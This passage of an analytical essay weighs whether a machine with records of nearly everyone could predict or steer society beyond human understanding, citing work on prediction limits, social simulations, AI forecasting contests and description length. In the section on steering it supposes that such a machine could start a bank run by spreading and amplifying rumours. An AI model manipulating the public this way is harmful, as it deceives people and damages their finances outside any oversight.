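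To work out what follows for businesses, they describe a headquarters and *N* local managers, such as those of a café chain. Headquarters can process information from *K* of the cafés. Coordinating a café with the others multiplies the return on its manager's effort by λ. A manager working alone could get a share α of the return that she would get by working with headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more value when

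λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

In a chain of 100 cafés where α is 0.5, coordination would have to multiply returns by about 15 if headquarters could process only ten cafés. If it could process all 100, a factor of just over 1.5 would be enough.

This result assumes that the managers' knowledge can reach headquarters. When Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume instead that managers can't hand over their knowledge, they find it better for the managers to own the cafés. So the formula shows why processing power matters once headquarters has the knowledge, but Hayek's dispute is about whether headquarters can get it.

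They accept that some knowledge will stay local, because people often read faces and tones of voice better than machines do, rare situations leave little data to learn from, and privacy laws may stop companies from pooling their data. But they expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

Others doubt that AI favours centralization. The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a restaurant owner with powerful AI could forecast demand in ways that once required a large company. The AI company Thinking Machines has sided with Hayek, writing that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately" by the people who acquired it at work, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2026). By contrast, *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of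 the Gaps* (2026) argues that events are already disproving the claim that AI cannot show entrepreneurial judgment. Even if that is right, an AI with good business ideas would still not know what other people know.

How much a machine could learn depends on the case. For example, a woman may be deciding whether to sell her flat. Her bank records her mortgage, and a property website records her searches. If she asks an AI for advice, she may explain that she wants to live nearer her sister, which no official would have found out in 1945. She may not mention that she is thinking of leaving her husband. The machine could guess this from her searches, but it could be wrong. Neither she nor the machine can observe how she will respond to a low offer until somebody makes one.

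Gaps like these would be serious for a planner who had to decide what happens to every flat. They matter less for Hibbard's argument, which needs a machine that observes enough to reason about society in ways people cannot. A partial record of 6 × 10¹¹ ties might be enough. The first premise is therefore plausible if it means that a machine could observe most of the dealings that leave a trace, but not if it means that a machine could know everything that affects what people do.

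### A simulated planner against simulated markets

One recent experiment seems at first to count against Hayek. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a central planner with two kinds of market in computer-generated economies, each with 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. (In a polycentric system, several partly independent bodies make the decisions.)

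The planner receives an estimate of how much of each product people want, with an average error of about 3% in the reported test. It then works out how much each industry must produce, using the equation

*x* = *Ax* + *d*

Here *x* is total output, *d* is what people want for final use, and *A* is how much of each product the industries use to make their own. The planner cuts the results to fit each industry's capacity and gives priority to essential goods. In the markets, firms adjust their output in response to prices over ten rounds. The second market also has mechanisms to smooth prices and cover shortages.

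A separate part of the program scored the results on eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality and corruption, and combined the scores into a single loss. The planner's average loss over ten economies was 0.102, compared with 0.307 for the ordinary market and 0.268 for the improved one. The planner also won in five test economies and in 100 more that Fernández Salguero generated later. A short automated search found no disruptions that would make it lose to the improved market.

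Fernández Salguero warns against treating this as evidence that planning works better in the real world. In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm, and no firm could enter them. The code also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.

The planner also had a large advantage in information. It received the true figures for *A* and for every industry's capacity, along with a slightly noisy average of the hidden local information in each region. The program therefore gave the planner much of the knowledge that Hayek thought a centre could not collect. In a real economy, as Fernández Salguero notes, firms may conceal how much they can produce and local offices may exaggerate what they need.

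The experiment does not model discovery either. Neither the planner nor the firms can invent a product or find a new way of making one, and innovation appears only as a penalty in the score. Fernández Salguero also admits that the planner is fully centralized, so the experiment does not test polycentric planning, despite the paper's title.

In a separate test, the program solved the basic equations for 2,600 industries in less than a hundredth of a second, which helps to settle the question about arithmetic.

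### When the observer changes what it observes

People, unlike the weather, often respond to forecasts. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned governments not to judge a new policy by past statistical patterns, because people change their behaviour when they expect the policy. For example, high inflation had often gone together with low unemployment. But if a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers who see it coming will ask for higher wages, and the pattern may break down.

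Recording more people does not remove this problem, since all the records come from life under the old policy. Hibbard's machine would have one advantage over a government, because it could watch people adjust from day to day and correct its model quickly.

Forecasts can change behaviour too. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. Suppose that 10% of a bank's depositors will withdraw their savings this week if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing one raises that share by half the forecast figure. A forecast of 10% would then lead 15% to withdraw, but a forecast of 20% would be correct, because 10% plus half of 20% is 20%. A machine that can predict how people will react to its forecasts can sometimes allow for the reaction and still be right.

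In other cases, any public forecast will be wrong. Suppose a bank run will happen unless the government guarantees all deposits, which it will do only if the machine forecasts a run. If the machine forecasts a run, the guarantee will prevent it. If the machine forecasts no run, the run will happen. The machine could keep an accurate forecast secret, but a secret forecast is useful only to somebody who acts on it, and a big enough action would also change what happens.

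In Hibbard's story, the Omniscience server talks to everyone through their electronic companions, so its own advice influences what people do. To predict society, it would have to predict itself. If a rival company ran a similar server, each would also have to predict the other. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly argue that in an economy run by AI, the machines themselves add to the number of situations a central plan would have to cover. A powerful observer might therefore make society harder to predict even as it collects more data. Hibbard gave a similar warning about greater intelligence in 2005.

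### Simulated societies

Nobody has built Hibbard's machine. The nearest attempts simulate a society instead of observing one, and use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to play the people. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), includes two well-known examples. AgentSociety simulates more than 10,000 people, and OASIS simulates up to a million social media users.

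The larger simulations save computing power by using the language model less for each person. In OASIS, some actions don't involve the model at all. AgentTorch, which simulated a million people during the Covid-19 epidemic in New York, used the model to generate one decision per demographic type and applied it to everyone of that type, as *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) explains.

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger simulation, of a billion people, run on a system named Light Society. Each simulated person was given one of 10,000 profiles based on answers to the World Values Survey, so about 100,000 people shared each profile. Each person agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral about a statement such as "The Earth is flat", and well-connected people tried to influence those around them. A small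 program trained to imitate the language model's answers replaced most calls to the model.

Guan and colleagues ran the flat-Earth simulation five times, using only the small program and changing which influencers were active, and the results varied by less than 0.01%. This makes the simulation a poor test of Hibbard's idea, because the choices of particular people average out in Light Society, whereas one phone call might start a real bank run.

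A later system, *SocioVerse2* (2026), can draw on about a billion descriptions of people. A language model wrote many of them. Another set matches overall statistics one at a time, so it might have the right share of old people and the right share of poor people but the wrong share of people who are both. Its developers say that nobody yet knows how closely a language model playing a person matches the way a real person decides.

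*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) argues that lifelike characters are not enough to make a valid model of a society. A language model can sound like a worried voter and still reach decisions in a way no voter would. Researchers often judge simulations by whether the conversations seem realistic, which doesn't show how the simulated people would respond if a law or a price changed. Much of social life also depends on things other than conversation, such as voting rules and how websites choose which posts to show. The same population may behave very differently if either changes.

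Other research supports their doubts. Using survey data from Turkey, *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found that separately simulated people give answers clustered around the language model's default, with less variety than a real population. *Social Physics* (2026) also notes that language models tend to give answers that are too similar.

Adding more people can also change how a simulated society works. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, studied gossip in a simulation with fixed rules, where each victim of bad behaviour told four others chosen at random. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which someone had heard relevant gossip fell from 75% to 1.3%, and gossip almost stopped affecting behaviour. A public record of bad behaviour kept the share near 93%. In a version with language models,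 gossip led to ten punishments in a group of eight, but in a group of 64 it reached none of 945 decisions.

Li and Tao say "not yet", and better data could improve these simulations. Where its records were good enough, a machine could replace invented people with observed ones. It would still have to infer what people had never told anyone and how they would react to something new. A simulated depositor might explain convincingly why she would leave her money in the bank when the real depositor was already waiting to withdraw it.

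## How much complete observation would let a system predict

The argument's second premise is that a machine with records of nearly everyone's dealings could predict or steer events that people miss when they rely on summaries. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined the extreme case, an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and wrote that for it "nothing would be uncertain". *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) quotes this passage, then explains why nobody knows how close a real forecaster could come to that certainty.

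They separate errors that better knowledge could remove from errors due to chance. In simplified form, their account is:

actual outcome = current prediction + gain from better data about the causes + gain from better data about past outcomes + gain from a better model + chance

If a forecaster made all three gains, its only remaining errors would come from chance. The predictive ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach, given the information available and the chance in the outcome. Suppose that, based on everything a bank knows about a certain type of depositor, each has a 70% chance of withdrawing her savings this week. The bank's best forecast is that each will withdraw, and it will be wrong for three in ten of them.

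More information can raise the limit on how accurate predictions can be. If a phone call from her brother would determine the outcome, a machine with access to the call could predict it correctly almost every time. Some of what looked like chance to the bank was information it didn't have. Hibbard's machine could predict more accurately than any bank, but how much more depends on how much of the apparent chance in people's lives comes from missing information.

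### Who will have a child

Births are a good test because governments record them reliably and biologists have measured some of the chance involved. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict, from data up to 2020, which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The competition attracted 147 researchers.

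The competitors had data from national registers and a much smaller survey. The registers covered the family ties, homes, jobs, taxes and benefits of all the roughly 6 million people in the age group, in most cases back to the mid-1990s. The survey also covered health, values, relationships and plans for children, and included 1,382 people whose later births the organisers knew about.

The organisers held back some of the people in each source to test the models, and scored the predictions with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one, with recall, the share of people who had a child whom the model had picked out:

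F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect model scores 1. About 15% of the people in the registers had a child, so a model that predicted a child for everybody would have perfect recall but 15% precision, and would score 0.26.

The best model using the survey had higher precision than the best model using the registers (91% versus 55%) and similar recall (66% versus 64%), which gave it a higher F1 (0.76 versus 0.59).

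These two scores are not directly comparable, because F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, and a larger share of people had a child in the survey (22%) than in the register data. The register model wrongly predicted a child for about 9% of the people who didn't have one. With the same error rates in a group where 22% had a child, its F1 would have been about 0.65.

Sivak and colleagues dealt with this by lowering the share of births in the survey data to 15%. The best survey score fell to 0.68 when they adjusted only the training data, and to 0.63 when they adjusted the test data as well. When they tested both winning models on the same survey participants, the register model made larger errors. Records on millions of people therefore predicted births no better than a survey of about a thousand.

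The survey's main advantage was that it asked people about their plans. A simple model that used only whether and when people said they wanted a child scored 0.64, and 38% of the survey entries beat it. This result fits the later version of Hibbard's idea better than the earlier one. Tax records and search histories may leave out a couple's plans, but the talking companions in the Omniscience story would probably hear about them.

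Training the register model on more than about 100,000 people improved it only slightly, although about 4 million were available. Two more advanced models, a fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on people's life histories, both scored 0.57, slightly below the winning model, which used an older method based on decision trees. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

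To estimate how well births could be predicted at best, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership, intentions and chance determined births. Couples who wanted a child tried continuously, but chance determined when they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth. Some couples who didn't want a child had one because their contraception failed. A model given everything except the results of chance scored between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on whether the simulation matched the survey or the registers and on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception.

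That ceiling is well above 0.76. To reach it, the best survey model would have to raise its recall from 66% to between 83% and 99% without losing precision. The true ceiling could be higher, since genetic or environmental data might explain some of what the simulation treats as luck. It could also be lower, because the simulation leaves out chance events in people's work and relationships. A machine that knew everyone's plans could probably predict much better than today's models, but it could not learn from any conversation which month a couple will conceive.

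### Hundreds of other outcomes

Births may be easier to predict than most events, because many people plan to have children. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes using a long-running study of children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. The outcomes were facts about the children and their families at age 15, which they predicted from data collected between birth and age nine. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

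Their score is the share of the variation between families that a model explains:

score = 1 − (the model's squared errors ÷ the squared errors from always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than guessing the average. The median score across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of them, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

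The most predictable outcomes were those that usually change slowly or follow a regular course. The models scored 0.63 on whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 on the child's height and 0.53 on household income. Complicated models added little even for these outcomes. A model that used only the child's sex scored 0.33 on height, and adding how tall the child had been for their age at nine raised the score to 0.62, as good as the best of the thousands of models. Across all outcomes, the median advantage over a model that used a single fact was 0.01.

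These results agree with those of the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from the same study. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reports that the competition drew 160 models to predict six outcomes. The best scores were 0.23 for whether the family had suffered material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job.

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that such low scores could show that lives are inherently unpredictable only if two conditions hold. First, competitors must have tried a wide enough range of models on enough data. Second, the low scores must not result from missing or badly measured facts. The challenge met the first condition only in part. Its models were diverse, but it had 12,942 facts about each family and only 4,242 families to learn from. The families were also poorer than average, and the children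 were teenagers, whose lives change quickly. Another study, of people in their forties, scored 0.53 on hourly wages.

The challenge also didn't meet the requirement that no relevant facts be missing. Researchers interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than predicted because people outside her immediate family strongly supported her, which the survey had missed. Other errors came from events after the last survey.

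A machine in constant contact with everyone could have seen the girl's friendships. It would also have seen the later events as they happened, so it could have made a new forecast every day instead of a single one six years ahead. Yan and Rahal point out that someone's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for the one three elections from now. Constant observation would likewise help by allowing forecasts closer to the event, but a forecast made the day before leaves little time to act on it.

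### How far a cascade will spread

The Omniscience server's special skill is predicting which ideas and products will spread by word of mouth. The bank run poses the same problem. Suppose each withdrawal prompts *R* others on average. The first prompts *R*, each of those prompts another *R*, and so on. As long as *R* is below 1, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R* × *R* + *R* × *R* × *R* + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

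If *R* is 0.90, one withdrawal leads to a run of 10 people on average, counting the first. If *R* is 0.99, the average is 100. A small error in *R* therefore causes a large error in the predicted size of the run. A machine that estimated *R* at 0.98, give or take 0.01, would have to allow for an average anywhere from 33 to 100. If *R* is above 1, this calculation no longer applies, and a run may either die out early or spread through the whole bank.

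Even a machine that knew *R* exactly could be badly wrong about the size of a particular run. The table assumes that the number of people each withdrawal prompts follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The standard deviation of run sizes, which measures how widely they vary around the average, is then the square root of *R* ÷ (1 − *R*)³.

| *R* | Average size | Standard deviation | Chance that the first withdrawal prompts nobody |
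|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 37% |

When *R* is 0.99, more than a third of runs end with the first depositor, while a few involve thousands of people.

Real cascades have been hard to predict too. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times users would repost a link on Twitter. They had 852 million posts by about 51 million users, and trained their models on three weeks of posts to predict the fourth. Like Cantrell and colleagues, they scored predictions by the share of variation explained.

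Information about the content of a post was almost useless, with a score below 0.05 even when the models were also given data on how well the same link had done before. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, brought the score to nearly 0.2. Adding how often people had reposted that user in the past raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with the most complete data. Past reposts alone did almost as well as all the other information combined.

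Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users to find out how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They could start the same post from the same user a thousand times and compare the results. When every post was equally infectious, a predictor given the starting user and the exact value of *R* scored 0.93 under conditions similar to Twitter's. When *R* averaged 0.20 but varied by 15% between posts, the score fell to 0.60, even though the predictor was still given the exact value for each post. Errors in the predictor's value of *R* also lowered the score. In one test, increasing the typical error from 20% to 30% of *R* reduced the score from 0.8 to below 0.6.

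The simulation used chance to decide whether each user passed a post on, so no predictor could have foreseen those choices. On the real Twitter, some of these choices have causes that a good enough observer could see. A user may ignore a post because she is asleep or has quarrelled with the person who sent it. The 0.60 is therefore a ceiling for someone who knows only the post and who started it, and Hibbard's machine would know much more.

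Music Lab, an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, came closer to rerunning history with real people. About 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors chose without knowing what anyone else had downloaded. The others joined one of eight separate groups and saw how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song.

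All the songs started with no downloads in every group, but different songs became hits in different groups. The songs people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. Someone who knew only how good each song was could not have predicted the hits, because early downloads attracted later ones.

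The groups contained different people, though, and a machine that knew each visitor's taste and order of arrival might have predicted more. It could also have waited to see which songs took an early lead. Martin and colleagues deliberately excluded forecasts that use the early part of a cascade to predict the rest, though they accepted that such forecasts are much more accurate. Hibbard's machine could make them continuously. It might not know in advance which depositor would start a bank run, but it could detect a growing run before any bank manager did.

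### Errors that double

In *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), Xu, Bi and colleagues name two possible sources of unpredictability. One is interaction, which can magnify or weaken the effect of a single event, as in a cascade. The other is chaos, in which tiny errors grow until a long-range forecast is useless. A chaotic system can follow exact rules without any randomness and still be unpredictable in practice, because nobody can measure its starting point perfectly.

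Suppose a forecaster's errors double every two days. After 20 days they have doubled ten times and are 1,024 times as large as at the start. If the forecaster measures everything 1,000 times more precisely, the errors take about 20 days longer to grow to the same size. In general,

extra days of forecast = 2 × log₂(improvement in precision)

so measuring a million times more precisely adds only about 40 days. Each further 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement, and quantum physics limits how precise any measurement can be. If errors doubled every two hours, as they might in a panic, measuring 1,000 times more precisely would add only 20 hours.

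This limit applies to weather forecasts, which are good for several days, but after about ten days the historical average for the date is usually a better guide to a particular day's weather. Laplace's intellect avoids the limit only because Laplace assumed it had perfect knowledge. A machine that learned about society from phones and conversations would have to infer much of what people think, and its errors would be far larger than a thermometer's.

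It is less clear that society is chaotic in this sense. Nobody has measured how quickly errors double in a forecast of a whole society, and the rate probably differs a great deal depending on what is being forecast. A rumour among nervous investors can grow by the hour, but many small disturbances fade away. Schools, for example, open in September regardless of what people said to each other in July. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but researchers have not settled how much this affects a person's behaviour.

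Chaos is a strong objection to the claim that a machine could predict everything about a society, but a weaker one to the claim that it could predict far more than people can. A machine with perfect data might also finish its forecast too late, because the outcome of some processes can only be found by running them step by step, a property called computational irreducibility.

### Whether poor forecasts reveal a ceiling

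Yan and Rahal think researchers should be slow to call anything unpredictable. A failed forecast shows that researchers could not predict the outcome with the data and methods they had. They cannot tell from it how much of the error was chance, because chance is the error left after every other source has been removed, and nobody knows when that has happened. For example, some kinds of biological data have only recently become possible to collect, and data that look worthless today may be useful in future models.

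This is a good reply to anyone who treats the median score of 0.03 as a fact about human life. It gives Hibbard little support, since the unknown ceiling could be low or high. It is also weaker against Sivak and colleagues, who estimated the ceiling from what biologists know about conception and pregnancy instead of inferring it from the competitors' failures.

The recent history of AI forecasting shows how quickly a poor record can go out of date. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same questions about politics, business, science and other subjects. On a yes-or-no question, a team's score against the other is

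100 × ln(its probability for what happened ÷ the other team's probability for what happened)

According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the AI team's average score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. The average was −1.25 by spring 2026. In the summer it was −0.26, a difference of less than 1% and a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

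In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged AI forecasters to be close to the top human level.

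Another comparison, ForecastBench, tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with them. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

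Some of those questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices show how likely the bettors think each event is. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that nobody had investigated whether the leading systems were making their own forecasts or mostly repeating market prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, then compared the forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices that the benchmark gave them. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price. None, including the superforecasters, did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons.

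Hayek would have expected a market price to be hard to beat, since it combines what many people know. The price may already be close to the limit of what can be predicted, or forecasters may lack the private knowledge needed to improve on it. A machine that listened to everyone's conversations would have some of that knowledge. Forecasting contests can't show how much better it would predict, because today's AI forecasters, like their human rivals, work mainly from news and other public sources. The contests have shown that machines can match the best human forecasters, but this isn't evidence that no machine could do better.

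### Totals and steering

A machine might predict a total well even if it could not predict what any individual would do. Suppose each of a bank's 10,000 depositors has a 10% chance of withdrawing this week, and none of them influences another. The machine can't predict who will withdraw, but it can predict about 1,000 withdrawals, with a standard deviation of only 30, because the individual variations mostly cancel out.

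Research on cascades and on families offers evidence that averages and combined measures can be easier to predict than individual cases or answers. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier study of Twitter whose predictions explained only about a third of the variation in size between individual cascades, but on average matched the real sizes almost perfectly. Cantrell and colleagues found that measures combining several survey answers, such as a family's overall hardship, were somewhat easier to predict than single answers, though the median score was still only 0.06.

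Individual surprises cancel out less in a total when people influence each other. If 1,000 depositors withdraw for reasons of their own and each withdrawal prompts 0.90 others on average, the expected total is 10,000 withdrawals, with a standard deviation of about 950. If each prompts 0.99 others, the expected total is 100,000 and the standard deviation is over 31,000, nearly a third of the total. Totals are therefore easiest to predict in calm conditions, when ordinary statistics already work well.

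The fact that totals can be predicted is a weak defence of Hibbard's argument. If a machine could predict only averages and totals, it would do what economists already do with a census and a price index, perhaps more accurately. Hibbard wanted it to replace population statistics with detailed knowledge of almost everyone. That knowledge matters most when one person's act can change the total, as in a bank run, but prediction is also hardest in those cases.

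Hibbard has a better defence in the other half of the premise, because steering can need much less foresight than prediction. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but she can watch it and hit it each time it comes near a flipper. To stop bank runs, a machine wouldn't need to know which phone call would start one. Suppose *R* is 0.99 and the machine, through its companions, persuades one in eleven of the people who would have joined a run to wait. *R* then falls to 0.90, and the average run shrinks from 100 people to 10, because cascades are sensitive to small changes, which is also why they are hard to predict.

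A machine could use the same sensitivity to start a run. It could spread a rumour in a hundred places and amplify it wherever it caught on, without predicting where that would be.

Steering also has limits. The machine has to keep watching and correcting, because a single push may have unpredictable effects in a chaotic system. People and other machines may be pushing too. For example, a central bank that reacted quickly could stop a panic that a much more intelligent system was trying to cause.

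A steering machine also has to know roughly what its actions would lead to. That requires conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if something else happens first. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of how a Democratic election win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. He thinks AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but he puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges.

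Some effective ways to steer a society are easy to understand. A government that guarantees all deposits also lowers *R*, because depositors no longer lose their savings by being last in the queue, and any depositor can see why that works. The machine would need the kind of reasoning Hibbard described only if it did better by sending each of 50,000 customers a different message, chosen for its effect on everyone else.

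## Whether the patterns that matter can be stated briefly

The argument's third premise is that the machine's useful reasoning about society has no version short enough for a person to follow. For example, explaining why 50,000 different messages would stop a bank run might take more text than a person could read, whereas one sentence can explain why a deposit guarantee stops one.

### Length and depth

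Description length is the size of the shortest statement that reproduces a pattern. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave a small example in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He arranged 64 letters in a square so that certain blocks recurred. He then named each recurring block and described the whole square in 35 symbols. If no part of the square could have been inferred from the rest, the shortest description would have been the square itself.

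Kolmogorov complexity measures exactly how briefly a pattern can be stated. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* defines it as the length of the shortest program that prints the pattern and then stops, however long the program takes to run. A very short program can print a million copies of the letter A. Most patterns have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than patterns. Of all the sequences of *n* zeros and ones, fewer than one in 1,000 can be printed by a program more than ten digits shorter than the sequence itself.

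No general procedure finds the shortest program that produces a given output. If people looked for a short version of an AI's reasoning and failed, they would not have shown that none exists, and in general the AI could not prove that either.

Kolmogorov complexity does not include running time, so it cannot distinguish a quick calculation from a very long one. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a separate measure, logical depth, which is roughly the time it takes to produce a pattern using the shortest program for it, or one nearly as short. A pattern can score high or low on either measure.

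| Example | Description | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| One planet's orbit round the sun | Short | Short |
| A cellular automaton with a simple rule, after a million steps | Short | Long |
| A large trained network answering one question | Long | Short |
| A simulation in which such a network plays a million people for a year | Long | Long |

If we ignore the other planets' pull, six numbers determine a planet's path, and a formula gives its position in a thousand years as easily as its position tomorrow.

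In the simplest kind of cellular automaton, each cell in a row is black or white. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so the whole rule can be stated by listing the next colour for each combination. Yet for some rules, nobody knows a faster way to find the millionth row than to work out all the rows before it. These rules appear to be what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible.

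A large network can answer a question in seconds, but it may contain a hundred billion learned numbers. Engineers can make it several times smaller by storing each number less precisely, but that still leaves far more than anyone could read. They could also describe the network by giving its training program and all its training text, but the text is usually longer than the network.

The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples has a short description, because the programs that generated it are tiny by comparison. But people can't learn from those programs why the colouring is impossible. A short description helps people follow a result only if the derivation is also short, or if they can break it into stages that make sense.

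### Forty facts about a depositor

Suppose that 40 yes-or-no facts determine whether a bank's customer will withdraw her savings. They might include whether she has seen a queue and whether her brother has withdrawn. In a simple rule, each fact adds or subtracts some points, and she withdraws if the total is above zero:

total = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₀*x*₄₀

Each *x* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rule needs 41 numbers, one for each fact plus a starting value. A clerk could apply it in a few minutes and see which facts mattered most.

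If the effect of the queue depends on what her brother did, the rule needs another number for that pair of facts. With 40 facts, there are 40 × 39 ÷ 2, or 780, possible pairs. Larger groups of facts may also have their own effects.

| What the rule allows for | Size |
|---|---|
| Each fact separately | 41 numbers |
| Each fact and every pair | 821 numbers |
| Every group of up to five facts | 760,099 numbers |
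| Anything at all | About 1.1 trillion rows, one for each combination of facts |

A person reading one row a second would take about 35,000 years to finish the full table. A computer could store the table's yes-or-no answers in 137 gigabytes, which would fit on many phones.

Filling in the table would be much harder. If the machine observed all 8.2 billion people once, it would see less than 1% of the rows. If the rule were arbitrary, those rows would not help predict the others, so even a perfect reasoner could only guess. Watching for longer would add rows slowly, since most people's circumstances change little from one day to the next. A machine can learn from observation only if the pattern is much simpler than the full table.

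The rule with 760,099 numbers is simple enough in that sense. Billions of observations could determine it fairly well if they were varied enough. A person could read all the numbers aloud in nine days, at one a second, but could not relate more than about four of the facts at once. The person might know every number and still not see why a particular depositor panicked and her neighbour didn't.

But a rule can involve many interactions and still be easy to understand. Suppose a depositor withdraws exactly when the number of yeses is odd. Every fact then interacts with all the others, because changing any one of them reverses the outcome, in a direction that depends on the other 39. Yet the rule can be stated in one line. A child could apply it by going down the list and remembering only whether the count so far was odd or even. She could also say at once what would happen if one fact were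 different, which is Hills's test of understanding.

Nobody withdraws money for this reason, but the example shows that the number of interactions is a poor guide to description length. It also shows that a rule that is easy to follow can be hard to find. If yes and no were equally common and each answer was independent of the others, an analyst who compared depositors on one fact at a time, or even ten, would find no pattern.

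The line is short only for someone who knows what "odd" means. Mathematicians can usually ignore this problem, because describing a pattern in a different language changes the length of the description by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters when the pattern is very long. But working through that fixed amount might take a human reader several years of study.

### Three possibilities

If the useful patterns in society can be stated briefly and applied without long calculations, people can learn them. A machine might find them first, but it could write them down, and economics students would soon be studying them.

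If society is computationally irreducible, the AI, like people, can predict it only by running a model forward one step at a time. Fast hardware might still let it finish before the events happen, so irreducibility does not rule out forecasting. But if the model's rule is short, people can learn it and run it on their own computers. They would then have all the insight the AI has, which is only the rule and the result.

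Hibbard needs a case between these two, in which society has real regularities but the shortest useful statement of them is very long. The rule with 760,099 numbers would be an example.

The machine's account of society would be impossible for people to follow only if it could not be shortened and its parts also depended on one another, so that readers could not understand it piece by piece. A telephone directory is long and has no short version, but anybody can use it because each entry makes sense without the others.

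Language is the best evidence that long patterns exist in human affairs. For decades, engineers wrote rules by hand for translation and conversation, and their systems never came close to the fluency of networks with billions of learned numbers. Some of what a network has learned is surely a list of separate facts, such as the capital of Mongolia or the spelling of "rhythm". It is less clear how much of the rest is made up of parts that depend on one another.

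The Dutch birth predictions, by contrast, are evidence against a very long pattern. If births followed one that showed up in the registers, the models should have kept improving as they learned from more people, but the gains soon became slight. A longer pattern might still appear in records of conversations, which the registers do not contain. The American study of children is a weaker test, because a few thousand families are far too few to reveal a pattern with 760,099 numbers.

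### Rooms and cubicles

Simon gave a general reason to expect short descriptions. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The cubicles all start at different temperatures. After several hours, the temperature is nearly even within each room but may still differ between rooms. After several days, it is nearly even throughout the building. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change from then on.

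Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the other parts only through totals or averages, such as the temperature of the room next door.

Simon thought societies were generally like this. The price of a product depends mainly on a few other products and a few overall figures, such as the average price level, although consumers complicate this by buying from most industries. Employees deal mostly with their own departments. Someone studying relations between two countries doesn't have to consider every pairing of their citizens. Simon called a general version of this idea the "empty world hypothesis", which holds that most things are only weakly connected to most other things. The earlier estimate of people's relationships fits this hypothesis well, since only about one in 55 million pairs of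 people has any tie.

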